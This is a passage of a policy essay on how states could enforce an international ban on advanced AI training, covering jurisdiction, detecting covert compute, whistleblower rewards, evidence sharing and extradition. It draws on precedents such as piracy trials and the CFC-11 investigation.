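Fox News gave an early count of 540 Somali suspects in custody across ten countries and reported that Kenyan trials took 12 to 18 months. Seychelles convicted more than a hundred people in nearly 20 trials over six years, according to Mogadishu Times' *Seychelles court sentences five Somalis to 12 years, concludes last piracy case*. Bruxelles2 (2015) reported that Seychelles had sent 114 prisoners back to UN-supported prisons in Somalia by March 2015.

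These courts also needed national laws that let them use the jurisdiction. InterManager reports that Seychelles changed its law so that it could try pirates caught beyond its own waters. In Kenya, a judge ruled in 2010 that the country's courts had no power over piracy outside Kenyan waters, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 2012.

A coalition enforcing an AI ban could likewise pay willing countries to hold trials. But the navies made their arrests mostly on the high seas, where they needed no government's permission. AI researchers live and work on some state's territory, so universal jurisdiction would help only if that state cooperated or the researchers travelled abroad. Universal jurisdiction could still make havens less attractive, because a researcher wanted in a hundred countries would risk arrest by visiting any of them.

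### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

The closest precedent for applying this idea to banned research is a draft treaty on biological and chemical weapons. The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic arms control project, began writing it in 1996 with the help of international lawyers. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2004) sets out the case for it.

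They argued that existing treaties deal mainly with states, although every weapons programme depends on the decisions of individuals. The biological and chemical conventions do not require a state to prosecute a foreigner who helped make such weapons elsewhere and then entered the country, and neither provides for extradition. A 1998 treaty on terrorist bombings and the ICC's founding statute cover only the use of weapons, not their development. By 2004 only a minority of states had passed relevant criminal laws, and those laws differed in their definitions and in the rights they gave defendants.

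The draft would make it an international crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use these weapons, or to build a facility to produce them. It would also be a crime to order, assist or attempt any of these acts. Defendants could argue that they reasonably believed their work was legal, but not that they were obeying orders or acting as officials.

Each party would have to claim jurisdiction over crimes committed on its territory, by its citizens or with intent to harm it. For use of the weapons, it would also have to claim jurisdiction regardless of who the victims were. For development, a party with no other link to the crime would have to act only if the suspect was on its territory. It would then have to extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. It would also have to tell the other states claiming jurisdiction that the suspect had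 been arrested and whether it intended to prosecute. Disputes between governments could go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

An AI treaty would depend mainly on the development rule, because the treaty's purpose is to stop projects before anyone uses the result. If D, a fourth country, had joined such a treaty, it would have to act against the researcher from B who changed planes there, even though no part of the project was in D.

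The proposal had some early support. The Netherlands presented it to an EU working group in January 2002, and in November Britain said it was ready to see the idea taken forward. Meselson and Robinson thought a UN committee could agree on a text in about a year. More than twenty years later, states have not adopted it.

No government seems to have given a definitive reason, but several things probably counted against it. Resolution 1540, from April 2004, met the most urgent concern by requiring national laws, without a new treaty, though it did not create universal jurisdiction. The United States had rejected a biological inspection agreement in 2001 and preferred informal coalitions. EUNPDC's *Evolution of the Norm Against Chemical Weapons* describes a wider move towards such arrangements, which avoid long formal negotiations.

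Governments with defence programmes also had reason to worry that foreign prosecutors would pursue their scientists and officials. In 2003 Belgium gave up its broad universal jurisdiction law under heavy American pressure, after complaints in its courts against American leaders. An AI version would raise the same worry, probably more strongly, because far more governments and companies do advanced AI research than make nerve agents.

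### Could building ASI be a crime against humanity?

Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that parties to their agreement might extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". Very few people would fit this description, because most of those who might build ASI expect it to benefit humanity. A charge of recklessness, meaning knowingly taking a serious risk without justification, would be more useful.

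Existing law does not fit either version well. The Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) defines a crime against humanity as any of several listed acts, such as murder or enslavement, committed knowingly as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The attack must also follow a state's or organisation's policy. A company training a model is not attacking anyone in this sense, and nobody has died if police stop it in time.

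The required state of mind is another obstacle. Article 30 (reproduced on Public.Law's *Rome Statute* page) normally requires a defendant to intend the harm or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent does neither. The Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, says that Article 30 does not include recklessness. Badar notes in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (2009) that ICC judges took a broader view in 2007, accepting a state of mind close to recklessness in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Later ICC decisions rejected that reading.

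Lawyers and philosophers have proposed new crimes that would avoid some of these problems. In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposes "postericide", which would cover intentional or reckless conduct capable of bringing humanity close to extinction. McKinnon compares it to drunk driving, which is illegal even when nobody is hurt, but concedes that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a separate crime, "omnicide", which would help less because it requires an intention to destroy humanity.

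The proposed crime of ecocide is closer to becoming law. *200 Words to Save the Planet* (Mackintosh, 2021) presents its definition, which covers wanton acts by people who know that severe environmental damage is substantially likely. "Wanton" includes reckless disregard for clearly excessive damage. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the ICC's statute in 2024. If they succeed, that would show that states can accept recklessness as part of an international crime. But a defendant who thought catastrophe unlikely could still escape conviction under the "substantial likelihood" test.

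McKinnon's comparison with drink-driving also suits the simpler offence of knowingly training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Drivers break the law when their blood alcohol exceeds a fixed level, and prosecutors do not have to prove that a particular journey was dangerous. A treaty like the Harvard Sussex draft could give its parties jurisdiction over this offence. Charging it as a "crime against humanity" would add stigma, but prosecutors would have much more to prove.

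The ICC would be a poor place for these trials. It tries people, not companies, as Pearce points out, and the United States and China have not joined it. Even among members, an amendment adding a new crime applies only to those that accept it. Pearce thinks governments are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over AI development. In January 2026, states began a four-year process towards a separate treaty on crimes against humanity, which Sadat (2026) describes in *Prevention and Punishment of Crimes Against Humanity*. But their starting text largely copies the ICC's definition, so covering reckless AI research would require a substantial and probably unpopular amendment.

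### How the United States applies its law abroad

A powerful state may not need a treaty. Extinction Bounties suggests that the United States could require anyone who does business with Americans to obey its AI safety rules, and cites three existing models for such a requirement.

The first is the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which bans bribing foreign officials. It covers American companies, foreign companies with shares listed on American exchanges, and people who further a bribe while in the United States. The German firm Siemens, whose shares traded in New York, paid American authorities $800 million in 2008 over bribery in countries including Argentina and Venezuela. But in 2018 a federal appeals court held that prosecutors could not use a conspiracy charge against a foreigner who fell outside the act's categories.

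Dollar payments offer a broader link. Dollar transfers between foreign banks usually pass through a bank in the United States, which gives American prosecutors a territorial claim. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to violating American sanctions by moving money through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. In the three-country example, if the company paid its researcher through a New York bank, American prosecutors might claim jurisdiction even if the United States was not one of the three countries. Congress would still have to make the payment or the research a crime.

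American export rules can also cover goods made abroad if the manufacturer used American technology or equipment. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million drives to the Chinese company Huawei without the licence these rules required. Since 2022 the United States has applied a similar rule to advanced AI chips, including those made in Taiwan. A foreign data centre may therefore be using chips it could not legally have received.

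These powers work best against organisations that need American customers, banks or suppliers, and less well against individuals. In 2011 the United States charged eight former Siemens executives and agents over the Argentine bribes, but by 2018, ten years after the company settled, only two had pleaded guilty. A researcher who is paid in local currency and never leaves the haven is at even less risk.

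### Blocking laws and retaliation

People outside the United States have no vote on the laws that Washington applies to them, and enforcement can change with American politics. In February 2025 President Trump paused new foreign-bribery cases, saying they hurt American companies, and the Justice Department later resumed them under narrower guidelines. An AI ban would look especially unfair if Washington punished foreign developers while exempting its own.

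Some governments forbid compliance with another state's extraterritorial laws. The EU's 1996 blocking statute bars European companies from obeying certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran unless they have permission. It also stops European courts from enforcing American judgments based on those sanctions. But many companies fear losing the American market more than breaking the European rule. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project in 2018, soon after the EU extended the statute to cover renewed American sanctions.

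China can retaliate more harshly. In 2021 its commerce ministry issued rules that let it forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and let Chinese companies sue those who comply. A law passed later that year allows the government to freeze assets and refuse visas in response to foreign sanctions. A cloud company with Chinese and American customers could therefore break one country's law by obeying the other's.

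China has also copied the American method. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese export licence. It suspended these rules for a year after a trade deal with the United States. If each power can cut off materials the other needs, American threats become less credible.

Defenders of extraterritorial law can point out that other countries sometimes adopt a rule they first resented. For two decades, the United States was almost alone in banning foreign bribery. In 1997, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and several other countries agreed on a treaty against it, which more than 40 countries have now joined. Extinction Bounties similarly argues that some governments would welcome American enforcement of AI rules because it would reduce their own risk. It also argues that armed conflict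 is very unlikely, since the rules would affect only a few thousand top researchers. But a government that sees AI as the basis of its future power may care a great deal about those researchers.

Scher and colleagues propose joint enforcement by the United States and China, which would remove much of this problem. Neither country would have reason to block a rule it had helped write, and a company would struggle if it lost access to both markets. Smaller countries could still complain that two powers had imposed the ban on them, particularly if they had no say over its limits.

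## Finding a hidden project abroad and gathering evidence

A state can have the legal right to prosecute a covert project but never learn that it exists. Investigators usually start with a hint that something is wrong, then have to find the site, work out who is responsible and collect evidence that a court will accept. In the 2010s, outsiders followed similar steps to find factories in China that were illegally using CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer.

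### A gas that should have been disappearing

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to shrink slowly as that stock ran down.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then only about half as fast. The paper calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or 25 percent, while countries were reporting almost no production.

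Unusual winds could also have slowed the decline, and the team's simulations suggested that they might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, which the simulations could not reproduce without extra emissions. Air rich in CFC-11 reaching an observatory in Hawaii had also begun to contain other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

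Measurements from Hawaii can't locate a source that far away, because the signal becomes more diffuse with distance, as the atmospheric chemist Matt Rigby told Eos. For *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues therefore used stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of how wind carries gases. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes (±3,000) more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and that the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They could not trace the rest, because few stations operate near other likely sources.

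### From two provinces to one defendant

More than 170 million people live in Shandong and Hebei, so the measurements could not identify a suspect. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning group, had been looking for one by contacting suppliers online, then buying and testing chemical samples. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces. Independent laboratory tests later confirmed that foam samples from some of these companies contained CFC-11, according to EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs*.

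Yang (2024) reports in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* that China's delegation to a treaty meeting in July 2018 called the accusations baseless and objected to EIA's "illegal evidence-collecting methods". Chinese officials had by then cleared nine of the 19 companies EIA had named and were still investigating the others. But other governments were alarmed, and Japan said it might be difficult to keep paying into the treaty's fund for developing countries, which gave more to China than to any other country.

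From August to October, Chinese inspectors checked 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in products from ten of them and discovered two production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the gas. At a meeting that November, China admitted that its monitoring was extremely weak. It later gave inspectors portable detectors and set up a hotline that paid rewards for tips.

A later court case suggests how much the first inspections missed. InforMEA's *被告单位德清明禾保温材料有限公司、被告人祁尔明污染环境案*, a case summary on a UN treaty website, describes the conviction of Qi Erming, who ran a foam company in Zhejiang province. The company bought 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 between August 2017 and June 2019, about 28 times what inspectors found at the two production sites. It kept buying for a year after the atmospheric findings became public. The court sentenced Qi to ten months in prison and fined the company 700,000 yuan, in China's first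 criminal case over the illegal use of an ozone-depleting chemical.

The crackdown seems to have worked. Global emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* that ageing foam caused part of the increase, so other researchers may have overestimated illegal production. Foam may explain part of the increase, but it leaks gradually as it ages and so cannot easily explain such a sharp fall just after the inspections.

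Foreign scientists and campaigners exposed the problem, but only Chinese officials could search the factories and charge Qi. If China had refused to act, other countries would have known roughly where the gas came from but had nobody to put on trial. The process also took seven years. Emissions began to rise in 2013, the first scientific paper appeared in 2018 and a court convicted Qi in 2020. A covert AI project could finish its work in much less time.

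Even good measurements do not always identify the source of emissions. HFC-23 is a by-product of making refrigerants. In 2023, at least 11,000 tonnes more of it entered the atmosphere than countries had reported, according to EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), an industry group's summary of findings by the treaty's scientists. Eastern China accounts for about 40 percent of the gap, and known sources elsewhere do not explain the rest.

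### Why AI research is harder to detect

Scientists abroad could measure the banned gas CFC-11 years after a factory had released it, because it stays in the atmosphere for about half a century. AI research releases no such distinctive gas. Its chips use electricity and give off heat, but so do factories, hospitals and legal data centres, and the heat soon disappears once the chips stop. Investigators who find a data centre cannot tell from outside whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

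The chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million probably have traceable owners too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns the chips does not tell us where they are. The research group Epoch AI has identified data centres that hold about 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large, visible sites. Satellites can reliably find such sites down to a power capacity of about 10 megawatts, enough to run the equivalent of roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This limit comes from a single study, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may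 be able to detect smaller sites.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers could not rule out a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. MIRI's post on covert projects gives a rough guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a search worldwide. That range covers all missing chips, which might be scattered among many owners, and the post predicts that the number will fall as chips wear out.

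The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the 10^24 FLOP training limit in the MIRI draft agreement, under the same fairly optimistic assumptions about chip performance as before.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High, though not certain if somebody hides it | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Good, unless somebody hides it | About 28 hours |
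| 1,000 | Poor by satellite | About 12 days |
| 8 | Very low by any known method | About 4 years |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore break the limit in just over a day and complete a run a hundred times larger in about four months. Satellites would help detect the very largest projects but could not enforce the limit alone. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to have more success tracking new chips from the factory. If that worked, investigators would only need to search for chips that existed when the ban began.

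Small research groups can be hard to find through their hardware. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100-equivalents, which uses about as much power as an electric shower. In Barnett's study, developers had worked out about half of the innovations with fewer chips than that. Until these groups needed more chips for larger tests, investigators would have to look for the researchers rather than their chips.

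Investigators may not have many people to look for. The MIRI author guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, progress in AI algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. Authorities could interview these researchers, and Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might supervise the interviews to prevent abuse. Authorities could also check financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Any such programme would put many innocent people under surveillance. It would also become less useful as AI systems took over more of the research, since investigators would have fewer people to question.

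### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Staff can reveal work that satellites cannot detect, as defectors did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects because of their information. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and people outside the United States can also claim.

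A reward set as a percentage of the fine would work less well for a covert AI project. The state offering the reward might be unable to collect any money from the project, and fines under current AI laws are often small. Thirty percent of California's $1 million maximum fine would be $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to give up a career. A fixed reward from public funds would be more dependable, and the US State Department already offers such rewards for information about terrorists and foreign hackers.

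Paying people abroad is much easier than protecting them. In 2014 a US appeals court heard the case of a Taiwanese compliance officer who said Siemens's Chinese subsidiary had fired him for reporting suspected bribery. The court ruled that the American law against retaliation did not protect him because the events took place abroad.

A whistleblower who exposes a government's secret project may need to leave the country, but ordinary asylum law might not help. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinions, and the government could say it was only prosecuting someone for leaking secrets. Refugees also usually have to leave the country before they can apply, and the government can punish relatives who stay behind.

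Scher therefore proposes guaranteeing asylum to the whistleblower's family as well. The guarantee could influence someone's decision to report only if it were already in place. The United States has a visa for informants in criminal and terrorism cases that can also cover their partners, children and parents. However, it allows at most 250 informants a year and normally requires a law enforcement agency to sponsor them. A coalition could agree in advance to admit AI whistleblowers on similar terms and to help them find work.

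Large rewards can also attract false reports, and defence lawyers will point out that a witness stood to gain millions from a conviction. Prosecutors would be safer using a tip to find documents, computer logs and other witnesses.

### Requesting evidence from another state

Suppose an engineer at the data centre in state C tells police in state A that A's company is using the centre for an illegal training run. A's prosecutors need the data centre's logs to prove it. They would usually request them through mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case.

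1. Prosecutors in A write a request that describes the suspected crime, the evidence they want and why they think it is in C.
2. A's central authority, usually an office in the justice ministry, checks the request, has it translated and sends it to the equivalent office in C.
3. C's central authority decides whether to help. Depending on the treaty, it may refuse because the conduct is legal in C, because it considers the offence political or because helping would harm C's security.
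4. A prosecutor in C obtains whatever court order C's law requires and serves it on the data centre, which may challenge the order.
5. C's officials review the logs and send them to A, often with a certificate that they are genuine. A may need C's permission to use them in any other case.

Mistakes in a request can mean starting the process again. In 2014 a Council of Europe committee found that requests for electronic evidence typically took six months to two years. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests.

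If C's data centre deletes its logs after 90 days, a ten-month process will finish too late to obtain them. A should ask C at once to order the data centre to preserve the logs, then send the full request afterwards. A would also need to send a separate request to B for the researcher's laptop.

Some close partners have quicker arrangements. Under an agreement that took effect in 2022, British investigators can send certain orders directly to American technology companies, and American investigators can send them to companies in Britain. EU rules adopted in 2023 normally give service providers ten days to answer an order from another member state, or eight hours in an emergency. But these arrangements require states to trust each other's courts, and a state that shelters a covert project is unlikely to agree to one.

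Scher suggests international search warrants, which a judge appointed with the host state's consent might approve. A warrant could be valuable because researchers tend to keep records of their ideas and experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets any member country request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one, and such a power may be of little use if governments are afraid to invoke it.

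### Why intelligence often stays out of court

An intelligence agency may find the project long before the police do. But a defendant normally has the right to see and challenge the evidence, and disclosing it can expose an informant or reveal how the agency intercepted the project's messages. The agency may therefore prefer to let the prosecution fail. If the information came from a foreign partner, the agency usually needs that partner's permission to release it. A court may also reject evidence that an agency obtained by breaking into a computer or bugging a home.

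Germany ran into this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2003 a Hamburg court sentenced Mounir el-Motassadeq, a friend of the hijackers, to 15 years in prison for helping them. The defence wanted testimony from Ramzi bin al-Shibh, an al-Qaeda member in American custody who might have supported its case, but the United States would not make him available. In 2004 Germany's highest criminal court overturned the conviction because the trial judges had not properly considered what the missing evidence might have shown. The United States later supplied summaries of interrogations, and after further proceedings Motassadeq again received a 15-year sentence in 2007.

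The International Criminal Court had a similar problem in its first trial. In 2008 its judges halted the case against Thomas Lubanga because prosecutors held more than 200 documents, obtained in confidence and mostly from the UN, that they could not show to the defence. The trial began in 2009, after the UN and the other sources agreed to a solution.

Governments can sometimes use secret intelligence to build a prosecution without fully revealing it in court. Under a 1980 American law, a judge can let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant can still get a fair trial. Britain generally bans the use in court of communications it has intercepted itself, so police there use them as leads to other evidence.

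Using intelligence as a lead is harder across a border. If country A's spies learn that a data centre in country C is training a banned model, A has to ask C to search it. C's judge may want to know why A suspects the building, and A may not be able to say enough to justify a warrant without exposing its source. If people in C's government support the project, the request itself could warn its organisers.

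Secret information is more useful when the aim is to stop the project. A government can share it privately with allies, ask a supplier to halt a shipment of chips, or confront C's leaders, all without satisfying a court. Mistakes are also more likely, because nobody outside the agencies can test the evidence.

### The two cybercrime conventions

Two treaties could help investigators get computer evidence from abroad. The older one is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. About 80 states have joined it, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not China, Russia or India. It deals mainly with crimes such as hacking, but its members also agree to help one another collect electronic evidence of other crimes.

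Under the convention, a member can ask another to preserve data quickly, and the data must then be kept for at least 60 days to allow time for a formal request. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point. Investigators may also obtain data stored in another member state without asking its government, if someone with lawful authority over the data agrees. In the example, a cooperative company in A could use its own account to give police its files on C's servers.

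The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian initiative. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. More than 70 states have signed, including China, Russia and Britain, and so has the EU. The United States did not sign in Hanoi. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and very few states had ratified it by early 2026.

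The UN Convention against Cybercrime appeals as a way to enforce an AI ban mainly because it could eventually bring in countries that have stayed out of the Budapest system. It provides for cooperation on electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Illegal training is not a cybercrime in the usual sense, but it would qualify if it carried a five-year maximum sentence rather than only a fine.

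Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other campaigners object to this wide scope. Some governments punish peaceful criticism or same-sex relationships with more than four years in prison, and could ask other countries for the private data of people they want to prosecute. Critics also say the convention leaves too many safeguards to national law and does too little to protect security researchers, who look for weaknesses in computer systems so their owners can fix them.

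Supporters reply that the convention has a general human-rights clause, which Iran tried and failed to have removed during the negotiations. A state may also refuse a request if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. But it does not have to refuse, and two repressive governments could readily help each other.

An AI ban could give such governments another pretext. Officials might accuse an exiled critic of restricted AI research and ask the host country for the contents of the critic's computer. An offence defined narrowly, by the number of chips or the size of a training run, would make false accusations easier to spot, because the requesting state would have to identify a particular cluster or run.

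Both conventions allow a state to refuse help that it believes would harm its sovereignty or security, so neither would force cooperation from a state determined to shelter a project. A government that valued a covert project would probably say that handing over the logs would cause such harm.

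## Extraditing suspects, or prosecuting them where they are

Suppose prosecutors in state A have the data centre's logs and can show what the researcher in state B did, but still need B to hand the researcher over. International law does not oblige B to do this unless B has agreed to. Asian and African delegations who discussed the question in Cairo accepted that customary international law creates no duty to extradite, according to a record from AALCO, a legal advisory body for governments in the two regions. Ceylon's delegation added that its law allowed extradition only to treaty partners. Other states sometimes surrender a suspect without a treaty, often in return for a promise to do the same.

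### From request to surrender

If country A fears that a researcher in country B will flee, it can ask B to make a provisional arrest before it sends a full extradition request. Under the UN General Assembly's model treaty, B may hold the researcher for up to 40 days while A prepares that request, which must include the text of the law, the arrest warrant and a description of what the researcher did. If the papers have not arrived by then, B must release the researcher but can make a new arrest once they do.

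A judge in B then holds a hearing, not a trial, to check that the police have the right person, that the conduct is a crime in both states and that no ground for refusal applies. Some countries, including the United States, also require enough evidence to justify a trial. In many countries a minister makes the final decision and can refuse even after the courts have agreed. In 2012, ten years after American prosecutors indicted a British hacker on charges of breaking into American military computers, Theresa May, then Britain's home secretary, blocked his extradition because of the risk that he would kill himself.

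The suspect can usually appeal against both decisions. If the appeals fail, B's police hand the person over, normally at an airport. A suspect who consents can skip most of these steps.

Appeals can make extradition very slow. British police arrested Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, at the request of the United States in April 2019. A judge refused extradition in 2021 because of his mental health, but a higher court reversed that decision after American promises about his treatment. The home secretary approved the extradition in 2022. Assange was still appealing in June 2024, when he made a plea deal and went free.

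An illegal training run might last 23 days, so extradition would come far too late to stop it. The provisional arrest is more useful for stopping the run, as long as the researcher's colleagues cannot finish it alone. If a judge in B grants bail, banning the researcher from using computers could matter more than taking their passport.

### What a red notice can do

If A does not know which country the researcher is in, it can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a red notice. Interpol's *Red Notices* page describes this as a request to police worldwide to find a person and arrest them provisionally. The notice is not an arrest warrant, and Interpol cannot make any country act on it. Some countries will arrest a person because of the notice alone, but according to Red Notice Monitor, a website that follows how governments use the system, the United States will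 not.

Interpol accepts requests only for serious ordinary crimes, and its constitution bars it from political and military matters. It rejects breaches of administrative rules unless they facilitate a serious crime or may involve organised crime. A charge of failing to register a chip cluster might therefore not qualify, while one of secretly training a model above a legal limit, with a maximum sentence of five years, would have a better chance.

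Governments also use red notices against their critics, which makes other countries less willing to rely on the notices. Red Notice Monitor cites a finding by Freedom House, an American democracy organisation, that Russia accounts for about 38 percent of public red notices but less than 2 percent of the world's population. Most notices are not public, so Russia's share of the total may differ.

A red notice is unlikely to get a researcher arrested in a country that supports the project, but it makes travel risky because the researcher cannot be sure how police at the next airport will respond.

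### Political offences

Most extradition treaties bar surrender for political offences. European governments adopted the rule in the nineteenth century because they did not want to send failed revolutionaries back to their enemies. In 1890 Angelo Castioni shot a member of the local government during an uprising in the Swiss canton of Ticino, then fled to England. English judges refused to return him because the killing was part of a political disturbance.

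Courts usually treat crimes against the state, such as treason and espionage, as political. An ordinary crime such as murder counts as political only if it is closely connected to a political struggle. A scientist who trained a model on hidden chips and claimed to be protecting national security would probably fail this test, because a patriotic motive does not by itself make a crime political.

The scientist would have a stronger case against extradition if A charged them with leaking secrets. In 1998 a French court refused to return David Shayler, a former officer of the British security service MI5 who had passed information to a newspaper, because it considered his offence political. Prosecutors who want extradition should therefore charge the scientist with illegal training, even if they could also prove espionage.

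An AI treaty could remove most of the remaining doubt. In 1997 the UN General Assembly amended its template extradition treaty so that an offence does not count as political if both states have joined a multilateral treaty that requires them to prosecute suspects they do not extradite. But B must still refuse if it has substantial grounds for believing that A wants to punish the scientist for their political opinions. A scientist who had campaigned publicly against the ban could argue this, sometimes correctly.

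Scientists who say they were working openly in the interest of science would more likely rely on freedom of expression. In May 2024 Britain's High Court let Julian Assange appeal against extradition partly because, as a foreigner, he might not have the full protection of America's free-speech guarantee. A researcher accused of publishing an algorithm could make a similar argument. It is much weaker for someone who ran a thousand chips in secret and published nothing.

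If the scientist works for B's own security services, these legal tests may make little difference. B's minister can simply refuse.

### Citizens and crimes committed from home

Many countries, including France, China and Brazil, generally refuse to extradite their own citizens, though Britain and the United States usually allow it. The refusal can protect people with only slight ties to the country. Samuel Sheinbein, a teenager from Maryland, fled to Israel after a killing in 1997. He had never lived there, but Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that he was a citizen through his father and that the law barred his extradition. An Israeli court then sentenced him to 24 years in prison, and Israel changed its law to make such refusals harder.

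The UN template lets a state refuse to extradite its own nationals, but if the other state asks, the refusing state must submit the case to its own authorities. The same rule applies when the crime took place partly on the refusing state's territory. This second ground could matter a great deal for the researcher in B, who worked entirely from home and may never have visited A or C.

In a similar British case, American prosecutors accused Lauri Love of hacking the US Army, NASA and the Federal Reserve from his parents' house in Suffolk. In 2018 the High Court refused to extradite him, partly because of his health and partly because British law lets a judge keep a case in Britain if much of the activity took place there and a local trial would be fairer. The judges urged British prosecutors to pursue the case themselves, but no trial followed.

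For most researchers on covert projects, nationality and location will probably be better defences against extradition than political or scientific arguments. A defence based on nationality or location does not depend on anyone's motives, and a sympathetic government can use it without defending the research.

### Death row and ill-treatment

Jens Soering was an 18-year-old German student in Virginia when his girlfriend's parents were murdered in 1985. British police arrested him the next year, and Virginia wanted to try him for a crime that carried the death penalty. The local prosecutor promised only to tell the judge that Britain did not want Soering executed.

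In the *Soering case* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain would violate the European Convention on Human Rights if it extradited Soering to the United States, where he could expect six to eight years on death row. Article 3 of the convention bans inhuman or degrading treatment, and the court ruled that this ban applies to extradition when a prisoner faces a real risk of such treatment abroad, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database. The judges also considered Soering's age and mental state. Germany had offered to try him, so refusing the American request would not have let him escape justice.

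Virginia ruled out executing him, and Britain surrendered him in January 1990. A jury convicted him of both murders, and he received two life sentences. Governments have relied on similar assurances since. The UN's model extradition treaty lets a state refuse extradition if the suspect could face the death penalty, unless the requesting state promises not to carry out an execution.

A government that treated illegal AI research as treason and made it a capital crime would make its suspects harder to extradite. Very long prison terms can also hinder extradition. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Belgium should not have sent a terrorism suspect to the United States, where he faced life imprisonment without a realistic chance of release. The court made such challenges harder to win in 2022, but a maximum sentence of ten or fifteen years would avoid the dispute.

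An assurance helps only if B believes it. A judge may accept one from a country with independent courts and prisons open to inspection, but reject the same assurance from a government that tortures prisoners.

### Trial only for the offences named

Once A has the researcher, it may try them only for the offences for which B agreed to surrender them, unless B consents to other charges. Lawyers call this the rule of speciality. It stops a government from extraditing someone for fraud and then prosecuting them for criticising the president.

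The US Supreme Court enforced the rule in 1886. Britain had surrendered William Rauscher, a ship's officer, on a charge of murdering a member of his crew. American prosecutors instead convicted him of inflicting cruel punishment on the man, and the court held that they could not try him on that charge.

The rule affects how prosecutors should prepare an AI case. If A requests the researcher's extradition over one illegal training run and later finds evidence of three others, it needs B's permission to prosecute those too. Under the UN template, this protection ends if the researcher stays in A for 30 or 45 days after becoming free to leave.

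### The European arrest warrant

The European Union has removed many of these obstacles among its members. Since 2004, a judge or independent prosecutor in one EU country has been able to issue an arrest warrant that is valid in all the others. Ministers have no say in whether to surrender the suspect.

The European Commission says courts should decide on surrender within 10 days if the suspect consents and within 60 days of the arrest if not. Police should hand the person over within 10 days of the decision. EU countries cannot refuse to send their own citizens for trial, but they can insist that citizens and residents return home to serve any sentence. They can also refuse to surrender someone who has already been sentenced if they agree to enforce the sentence themselves.

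In 2024, EU countries issued 14,458 warrants. Surrender took 24 days on average when the suspect consented and about 58 days when they did not. The European Commission's *Replies to questionnaire on quantitative information* (2026) also reports that a higher share of arrests led to surrender in 2024 than in 2023.

The European Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2025) has a fuller breakdown for 2023, although some countries did not answer every question.

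| European arrest warrants in 2023 | Number |
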